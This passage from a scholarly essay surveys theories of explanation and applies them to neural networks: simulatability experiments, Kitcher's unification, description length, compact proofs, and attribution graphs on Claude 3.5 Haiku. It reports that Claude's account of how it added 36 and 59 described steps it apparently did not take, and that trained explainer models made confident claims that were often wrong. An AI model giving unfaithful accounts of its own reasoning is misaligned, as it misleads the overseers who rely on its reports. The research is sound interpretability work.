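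People may benefit much less than these figures suggest. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a modified version. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, only about 5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than the gain in accuracy justified. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and led some participants to abandon a correct prediction.

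In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. The models could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. It is therefore risky to infer from experiments with language models that an explanation will help people.

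### Explanations of different kinds

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions, which score parts of the input by their influence on the output. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, in 1,204 pairs. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

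| Explanation of the first answer | Change across the three models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A sentence and its most influential word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| An attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

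A fixed template that quoted a sentence did much better than a smooth rewriting, so fluency clearly wasn't what made an explanation useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but it may have revealed too much. In one published success, the model had reasoned that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini could infer that the model would give no answer. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points and about the other two models by 18 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3.

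Karvonen and colleagues studied less tidy cases with an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected behavior in real conversations and edits the prompts to find what causes it. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its answer gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this error in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The resulting explanation is that the names "max" and "min" caused the error.

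The researchers then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on tens of thousands of explanations like this one. They tested whether the models' explanations of new behavior helped other language models predict the effects of changes to the prompt. The explanations did not help before training. After training, they helped weak predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The trained models made specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

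The same explanation can therefore score positively with one predictor and negatively with another. This is a problem for using simulatability to test whether something is an explanation in Hempel's sense, because in his account that depends on the premises and the conclusion, not on the reader.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested three interpretability tools that describe a model's internal activations in words. None improved Claude Opus 4.8's predictions, even though such tools had helped researchers find behaviors deliberately trained into models. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but one tool's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The study excluded tools that intervene on the model, because they could approximate the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess.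 The tools' failure to improve predictions is evidence against using them to predict behavior, but the test did not measure whether they reveal anything about the model's internal computation.

The scoring also leaves out causes like the one in the paresis example. A claim that a change to the prompt affects a behavior counts as true if the change shifts the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift is at most 15. Suppose a model shows an odd behavior in 10% of its responses when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and never without it. The phrase seems to belong in an explanation of the behavior, but a claim that removing it affects the behavior would count as false.

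### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A predictor can also do well by solving the model's task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models with up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. But on several datasets, predictors matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior, which means they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

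The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed words such as "Professor" and "Scholarship" as evidence against "dentist". Both led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped more on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the predictors were worse at solving the task themselves.

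One remedy is to hide the names of the categories, so that the predictor has to answer "Class 0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues got around this with an explanation that associates Class 0 with the concept "surgeon". The explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with. Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for this, because only the predictor who sees the explanation learns what Class 0 means. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately uninformative explanation like this one in such tests, to measure how much the leak raises scores. Their results may not carry over to larger predictors.

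### Do the results conflict?

The experiments mostly measure different things. When the input is a short list of features, naming the important ones is often enough to answer the follow-up question. In a long conversation, an explanation can be correct without mentioning the change that the follow-up question is about. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference in tasks may explain why their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. The choice of follow-up questions also matters. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage over later justifications on Hong and Roth's yes-or-no questions, but it had a large advantage when the original and follow-up questions concerned the same passage.

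Studies disagree more directly about whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of how one of them behaves, then repeated the experiment with the other as the target. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This result and the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found could both be real, because the substitute explainers in Mayne and colleagues' study saw only one answer from the target model, while the other model in the training experiment saw thousands of examples. If a model's self-knowledge consists mainly of facts about how it usually behaves, another model could learn them by observation.

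In a test with a proper baseline and no leaks, a high score is good evidence that an explanation conveys something true about how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. A low score is harder to interpret. Erasmus and colleagues would count a derivation from all of a large network's weights as an explanation, but a person given the weights would probably predict the network's outputs no better than before. When Hempel claimed that explanations could have served as predictions, he meant that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that a reader could work it out in time.

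A perfect prediction score does not show that people know how the model works. The explanation "The bank refuses anyone whose income minus debt is below 2" lets people predict every decision by both network A and network B. So does the claim that the network adds 10 and then subtracts it, which is false of A. Testing applicants outside the usual range would not distinguish the networks either. Network B's score is the greater of x1 − x2 and −10, so it is at least 2 exactly when network A's score is.

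To distinguish the networks, the test would need questions about changes inside them. If an engineer forced network A's surplus unit to 0, the refused applicant's score would fall from 1 to 0. Forcing network B's hidden unit to 0 would lower the score to −10. Neither result can be predicted from the rule about income and debt.

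## Is the best explanation the one that covers most with least?

The rule "the bank refuses anyone whose income minus debt is below 2" leaves out the hidden units of both loan networks, but it covers every refusal in a single line. According to the unificationist account, the rule is explanatory because it covers so many cases with so little.

Michael Friedman proposed the idea in 1974. His main example was the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists already knew how a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are related, how fast different gases spread, and how much heat each gas absorbs as it warms. The kinetic theory replaced these three facts with one, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws cover the orbits of planets and the fall of objects near the Earth. Friedman concluded that science increases our understanding by reducing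 the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation.

Counting facts is hard because joining the law about gas pressure to Galileo's law of falling bodies with "and" turns two laws into one sentence without explaining either. Roche and Sober recount in *Explanation = unification?* that Friedman therefore counted statements that are independently acceptable, meaning that someone could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. Experiments on gases can support the first half of the joined sentence without supporting the second, so it still counts as two. Friedman admitted that he had little to say about what independent acceptability is, and Roche and Sober argue that his use of it has serious problems.

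### Kitcher's argument patterns

In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead of laws, as an alternative to the covering-law account. He developed this version in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). An argument pattern starts with schematic sentences, in which letters replace some of the terms. Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, and a classification specifies which sentences are premises and which follow from others. The table shows a pattern for the bank's refusals.

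| Schematic sentence | Classification |
|---|---|
| Applicant *a* has income *I* and debt *D*, and *I* − *D* is below 2. | Premise |
| Every applicant's score is their income minus their debt. | Premise |
| The score of *a* is below 2. | Follows from the first two sentences |
| The bank refuses every score below 2. | Premise |
| The bank refuses *a*. | Follows from the third and fourth sentences |

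The filling instructions would tell us to replace *a* with an applicant's name, and *I* and *D* with the figures on the application.

Kitcher compared sets of patterns by three criteria. A set unifies better if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning they put stricter conditions on the arguments that fit them. Without the third criterion, unification would be trivial, because the pattern "P, therefore P" fits any statement and could derive everything we believe by itself. At the other extreme, a pattern can be so strict that only one argument fits it. Kitcher gave no formula for weighing the criteria against each other, and he accepted that there may sometimes be no fact about which set is best.

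He used the term "explanatory store" for the set of derivations that best unifies a community's beliefs, and held that an argument must belong to the store to count as an acceptable explanation. We therefore cannot judge an explanation in isolation. The postcode argument's pattern, for example, covers only applicants whose postcode starts with 7. The bank's other refusals would need further patterns, while the pattern in the table covers them all.

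Kitcher also argued for starting from general patterns rather than from the causes of each event. Noble gases such as neon don't react with other elements because their outermost electron shells are full. Each time neon meets another element, we could in principle trace the complete history of all the molecules involved, but the full shells would be one detail among many. We need a general account of how elements bond to identify that detail as the important one. A trace of every activation in a large network has the same problem, because it includes the activations that matter without distinguishing them from the others.

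### Does a trained classifier unify anything?

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, applied these criteria to the mammogram network that Erasmus and colleagues claimed to explain by its weights. The derivation is stringent enough, because only numbers taken from the image may replace its letters. But it covers a narrow range, since the network only classifies breast tissue. It also needs an enormous number of premises, because Prasetya counts the information about each weight as a premise. Prasetya dismisses joining these premises into one long sentence as a trick, much as Friedman did. Prasetya concludes that AI systems in general do not provide unifying explanations, so on this account complexity does make something less explainable.

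Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that adding a network's weights can make a set of patterns less unified, but argue that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, just a less impressive one. This claim is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's requirement that an explanation belong to the best set. It would also readmit the postcode argument as an explanation, because that argument belongs to a less unified set.

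Erasmus and Brunet also reply that unification is a property of theories, so critics should look at AI research as a whole. Researchers use gradient descent to train very different networks, use the same ResNet architecture for many tasks, and approximate many kinds of network with decision trees. Erasmus and Brunet concede that AI may not have its Newton or Darwin yet, but see some unification in these shared methods. But a widely used method is not necessarily a widely used explanation. Gradient descent helps explain how both a good and a bad mammogram classifier got their weights, but not why either called a particular image dense.

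A better reply to Prasetya is that Kitcher counted patterns rather than premises. The formula for a ReLU unit is a single pattern that covers every such unit in every network. The weights can go into the pattern as fillings, as masses and positions go into Newton's laws. A few more patterns would cover the other operations in a ResNet. By this count even the largest network does well, but so does a network with random weights, because everything that distinguishes one network from another is now in the fillings, which Kitcher did not count.

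The loan example suggests that the failure Prasetya found comes from describing the network by its weights, not from the network itself. Describing network A by its weights takes six numbers and a calculation for each unit, while the rule takes only one subtraction and one comparison. Prasetya leaves room for this, because the conclusion holds "unless there is a smaller set of principles" from which someone could derive the weights. Even that condition is stricter than necessary, since networks A and B have different weights and the rule yields all their decisions without yielding the weights of either. Whether the mammogram network has a comparably short rule is an empirical question that counting its weights doesn't answer.

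A mammogram classifier covers only mammograms, however it is described. But an auditor wants to explain the classifier's outputs, so an explanation that covered all of them would be broad enough.

### Description length

Information theory offers a way to count both the rule and the fillings. The minimum description length principle recommends the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete message about the data, measured in bits (zeros and ones). Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write it as

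L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | M) is the length of whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data exactly.

Suppose a receiver has the incomes and debts of 1,000 applicants and needs to know the bank's decisions. The table shows the length of four messages, assuming the receiver already knows how many errors each rule makes.

| Message | Bits for the rule | Bits for decisions or exceptions | Total |
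|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all decisions | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| An exact rule | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A shorter rule with 50 errors | 10 | about 282 | about 292 |
| A shorter rule with 1 error | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |

Identifying the 50 decisions the rule gets wrong takes 282 bits, because there are about 2^282 ways to choose 50 applicants out of 1,000. Halving the length of the rule has made the whole message almost 15 times as long.

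The last row shows a danger in minimizing the total. The exact rule and the rule with one error have practically the same total, so the principle gives no reason to prefer the exact rule, which is true of every applicant. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem when they apply the principle to explanations of networks. Researchers can compute exactly what a network does, so they can first limit how far an explanation may depart from the network's behavior, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

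A code can also shorten a list without explaining it. Since the bank refuses 68% of applicants, a code with shorter signals for refusals than for approvals could reduce the list to about 904 bits without including any information about why the bank refuses anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but usually no easier to understand. They regard explanations as the kind of compression that helps people understand.

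### What interpretability researchers shorten

The most common approach shortens the description of a network's activations. Researchers learn a large dictionary of directions, a few of which add up to approximately a layer's activations on any one input. They can then list the few active directions and their strengths instead of hundreds of activations. Transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with a simpler approximation, use such dictionaries.

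Adding entries to the dictionary shortens these lists but makes the dictionary itself longer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting problem called feature splitting, where several narrow entries replace one broad one. In the extreme case, every training example would have its own entry, and the dictionary would just be a list of cases, or in Kitcher's terms, a set of patterns with one instance each.

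Bushnaq and colleagues try to shorten the description of the parameters instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. The method looks for subcomponents of which only a few matter for any given input. Removing the others in any combination, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversarial procedure searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

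They applied the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, it used about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. The short description is rather rough, because with only the important subcomponents active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. The method does seem to limit feature splitting, though. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the transcoders they tested used more entries roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

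The subcomponents also raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, but they no longer had a clear lead when the researchers trained all the methods for the same objective. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents were not always safe to remove. Removing harmful combinations found by a 20-step search changed the model's output distribution by 0.83 on a standard measure, and a 320-step search found combinations that changed it by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition needs to survive every such attack, but they want theirs to be more robust.

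They also state that they want a short description of the computation, and that a short list of parameters is only a stand-in for it. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

Gauderis and colleagues propose measuring a description of a model's computation by adding the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they connect to the number needed to relate those parts to concepts that people understand. If a new way of dividing up a network takes 30 fewer bits for the parts and connections but 40 more to relate the new parts to familiar concepts, the explanation is 10 bits longer by this measure. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the second quantity for any real network.

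### Compact proofs

In an earlier paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured brevity by the length of a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copy the numbers they attend to. They used this mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

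The proof that network A always computes income minus debt works the same way. Checking incomes and debts in steps of 10,000 euros would take 121 calculations and miss all the values in between. Knowing what the two hidden units do reduces the proof to two cases.

The result for the transformers was not as clean. The table shows roughly how many arithmetic operations three kinds of proof take, and the average accuracy each could guarantee.

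| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee much more, because the description of the mechanism is imperfect and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the description leaves out. For example, removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position left average accuracy practically unchanged. But many such small deviations could in principle combine to produce a wrong answer, and without knowing their structure, nobody can rule this out without a lot of computation.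 Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to short proofs.

*Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source, because the guarantee reflects an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects its simplicity. The test is unusually strict, since being right only on typical inputs doesn't improve an explanation's score. It may be too strict for large networks, where much more would be left unexplained.

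### Where brevity misleads

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The loan rule is short in a language that already has subtraction and comparison, but much longer in one where they must first be defined. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But that program could easily be longer than 20 bits, so the limit offers little help in choosing between short explanations. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to representations that people find easier to interpret. They can prove that compression improves the explanation if this ordering is correct, but getting it right requires knowing beforehand what people find easy to interpret.

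Some behavior may have no short description. There are 2^1000 possible ways to decide 1,000 applications, and fewer than one in a thousand of them can be described in under 990 bits, because there are too few short descriptions to cover the rest. Training makes a network's behavior far from random, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks may memorize some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. They call it a conjecture that people can understand the general methods that networks learn. Gauderis and colleagues say that if a network has no simpler interpretation, the failure to compress it will show this. But a failed search could also mean that the researchers used the wrong method. If a network has memorized 1,000 answers, a list of them describes its behavior better than a short rule that gets 50 wrong.

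A short description can also match a network's behavior and miss its mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate set of parameters for each training example, chosen only to reproduce the right output. It would fit every example perfectly and use one component at a time, yet someone could construct it without looking inside the network. They rule it out by requiring that unimportant components be removable in any combination. The measure that Gauderis and colleagues propose has a related weakness. If we start by treating network A as one undivided part, we may redescribe it as network B, which computes the same function with one fewer hidden unit. The result is shorter, but it misdescribes how A works. Starting from a description that lists A's hidden units separately would prevent this.

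Sometimes the correct explanation is the less unified one. Roche and Sober give the example of a rose and a fire hydrant that are both red, but for unrelated reasons. The bank refuses one applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, and another with an income of 3 and a debt of 7. One rule covers both refusals, but inside network A the first applicant's score comes from the surplus unit and the second's from the shortfall unit. Explaining how the network reached those scores therefore takes two different answers.

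Unification also has trouble with the direction of explanation. Kitcher thought his criteria could exclude backward arguments. They could exclude deriving an applicant's income from their score and debt, for example, because a pattern that derives income from wages and hours would also cover people who never apply for a loan. But Barnes argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* that unifying power alone can never account for the direction, and the calculations inside network A support this. Three patterns derive its values in the order in which the network computes them: the surplus unit from income and debt, the shortfall unit from income and debt, and the score from the two units. We could instead derive the score as income minus debt, the shortfall unit as before, and then the surplus unit by adding the shortfall to the score. For the refused applicant, this correctly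 gives a score of 1, a shortfall of 0 and a surplus of 1. This alternative uses the same number of patterns, reaches the same conclusions about every applicant, and has simpler formulas.

A unificationist could reply that the forward order works for every network, while the backward order depends on network A's particular arithmetic. That is true, but the surplus unit would still produce the score if network A were the only network. An engineer could confirm this by forcing the score to 5 and seeing that the surplus unit stays at 1.

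## What does tracing the causes inside a network require?

In network A, the surplus unit produces the score, not the other way around. Salmon's causal-mechanical account (1984) starts from asymmetries like this one and explains an event by tracing the processes and interactions that produced it.

Salmon first needed a way to tell causal processes from things that only look like them. A car driving past a wall is a causal process, but its shadow on the wall is not. His test was whether something can transmit a mark, meaning a local change that lasts without further help. A car that scrapes a post still has the scratch a kilometer later, but a shadow distorted by a bump in the wall regains its old shape after passing it. A causal interaction happens when two processes meet and both stay changed afterward, as when two cars collide and dent each other. In the 1990s, Salmon replaced marks with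 conserved quantities such as energy and momentum, because he wanted a definition that didn't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

Taken literally, the account applies to the electrical signals in the computer that runs a network. Philosophers disagree about whether the network's arithmetic is causal too, but interpretability researchers work as if it were. One of their basic tests resembles Salmon's. If we raise the surplus unit's output by 0.5 for the refused applicant, the score rises from 1 to 1.5, so the mark reaches the output. If we instead raise the shortfall unit's weighted sum from −1 to −0.5, the unit still outputs 0 and the mark disappears.

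### Which processes matter?

A process can lead to an outcome without helping to explain it. Christopher Hitchcock illustrated this with a game of pool. A player's cue strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. Both momentum and a smudge of blue chalk pass from the cue to the cue ball to the eight ball. We can trace both equally well, but only the momentum explains why the eight ball went in. Salmon accepted in 1997 that a connecting process explains an outcome only if it is also statistically relevant to that outcome.

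Network A has the same problem. For the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 7, the shortfall unit outputs 4, the score is −4 and the bank refuses. We can trace this refusal from the debt through the shortfall unit to the score. But without that unit the score would be 0, and the bank would still refuse. Deleting the unit would never change a decision, because approval requires a surplus of at least 2, and the unit outputs 0 whenever there is a surplus. We can't learn from a trace alone that the unit affects some scores but no decisions.

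The new mechanists deal with part of this problem by starting from the phenomenon. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza applies their theory to neural networks. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's 2000 version, a mechanism consists of entities (parts with certain properties) and activities (what the parts do to produce change). Their organization determines how they produce the phenomenon together. Researchers usually find a mechanism by breaking the task into smaller functions (decomposition) and showing which parts perform them (localization). They may also build a working model from what they have learned (recomposition).

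In network A, the entities are the units, and their activities are weighting, adding and rectifying. The organization of the units matters as much as the units themselves. If the output unit added the shortfall instead of subtracting it, the same two hidden units would measure the size of the gap between income and debt, regardless of which was larger, and the bank would approve the applicant who owes 40,000 euros more than they earn. Which parts belong to the mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. The shortfall unit is part of the mechanism that produces the scores, but it isn't needed to produce the decisions.

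### The case for coordinated discovery

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that XAI needs explanations that trace the causes inside a network. Most XAI researchers match separate methods to separate questions, and the answers together don't explain how the whole system works. For example, people could fool the image model CLIP by sticking a label that read "phone" on an apple. A method that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

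The main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers grouped neurons by the images that activated them most strongly, then followed the connections backward from neurons that seemed to detect curves. They tested these neurons on artificial images to rule out the possibility that the neurons detected particular curved objects rather than curves in general. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand so that it followed the same algorithm, and its responses closely matched those of the original. The circuit contains about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

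Kästner and Crook call the rebuilt circuit a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. But comparing responses is not always a severe test. A hand-built copy of network B would match network A's scores for every applicant in the range, although the copy works differently from A. The curve study is more convincing because its researchers also had evidence from the individual neurons and weights.

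Zou and colleagues propose looking for high-level concepts in a network's overall activity instead of breaking it into circuits. Kästner and Crook reply that such work also counts as mechanistic interpretability, because it looks for robust patterns that play a role in the system's behavior. This broader definition makes Kästner and Crook's proposal easier to accept, but it no longer specifies what kind of part researchers should look for. No one has yet shown that a whole large model can be explained mechanistically, as the curve study covered only the first five layers of one classifier.

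### Attribution graphs

The AI company Anthropic has made a more ambitious attempt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing how a language model arrives at its next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers started by finding features. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active at each token. Many features respond to something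 recognizable, such as references to Texas.

The next step is to link the features. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The effects on a feature add up to its total input. In network A, the refused applicant's income contributes 5 × 1 = 5 to the surplus unit, and the debt contributes 4 × (−1) = −4, for a total of 1. An attribution graph shows these effects as links between features. The researchers remove the weakest links and group similar features by hand.

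The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test the graph's claims on the original model by suppressing or adding groups of features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

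This is better evidence than a trace alone, because it shows that the answer depends on which state the features represent. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the evidence doesn't show that Claude always needs the intermediate step.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel paths that together produce 95. One estimates the sum at around 92. Another finds the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

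Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Claude had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

The addition-table feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

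When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, rather than the method Claude had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data and learned to add through a separate process.

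Claude's explanation would do well by some of the other standards. The school method gives the correct sum for any two numbers, so it lets people predict Claude's answer whenever Claude is right. It also provides a valid derivation of 95. But Claude's explanation fails as a causal-mechanical one because it describes steps that, as far as the researchers could tell, Claude didn't take.

### What the graphs leave out

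Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgment, and the cases they published are successes. In a separate test on a smaller model, the largest transcoder's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, after the researchers excluded those that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

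The most obvious gap in the graph is attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that information had moved from that option to the answer, but not why Claude had selected it. The researchers also couldn't trace what had led Claude to refuse a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, because error terms accounted for almost everything at the scrambled words.

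The graphs also omit inactive features by default. In the graph for the refused loan applicant, the shortfall unit would be missing because its output is 0. But an inactive feature can be part of the explanation. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question instead of declining, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

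Even an accurate substitute model may work differently from the original. One layer after an intervention, the two models responded fairly similarly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. Some of the agreement also comes from the test design, because the researchers hold certain layers fixed when they intervene. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

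Later researchers have tried to close some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. Bushnaq and colleagues' method needs no substitute, because it divides up the model's own weights. Others have gone back to individual neurons, also to avoid needing a substitute.

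### What does removing a part show?

The interpretability company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B that mattered to the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model correctly answered "Scar", but without these neurons it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons made little difference.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much such a demonstration proves, using smaller models and different neurons. In one experiment, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other questions also had almost no effect. Their values hardly varied from question to question, so there was no evidence that they represented anything about a particular capital.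 The model may need these neurons to work properly without using them to determine which capital to choose.

Copying in values from other inputs can mislead too. Setting network A's shortfall unit to zero never changes a decision. But suppose the network is scoring someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, and we give the unit the value of 4 it had for the applicant with a debt of 7. The score falls from 3 to −1, and an approval becomes a refusal. No real applicant has both a surplus and a shortfall, so this result doesn't show that the unit matters to any decision the bank makes.

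In a second experiment on two-step questions like the riddle, Yavuz copied values from the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into 12 neurons. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then ranked the answer to the first step above the correct answer. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause the change alone. Copying values from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

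### More than one circuit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues argue for caution about assuming a single correct explanation. They tested whether explanations are unique on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed this function perfectly on their own. On average, they could label the units of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

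They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where intervening had the same effect as intervening on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number. Language models are much larger and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how many explanations would fit them.

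Theory suggests that large models have the problem too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behavior. A large network has so many subsets of connections that some add up to nearly the same result, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, small differences between the sums don't change the answer.

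In experiments, the circuit researchers find also depends on the examples and units they choose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task but not specific to that task, while circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but varied between examples. The choice of units therefore affects whether a task seems to have one mechanism or many.

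However, different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, and even between repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency. But connections found only with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in networks that used separate components for two rules, so the result wasn't simply due to weak tests.

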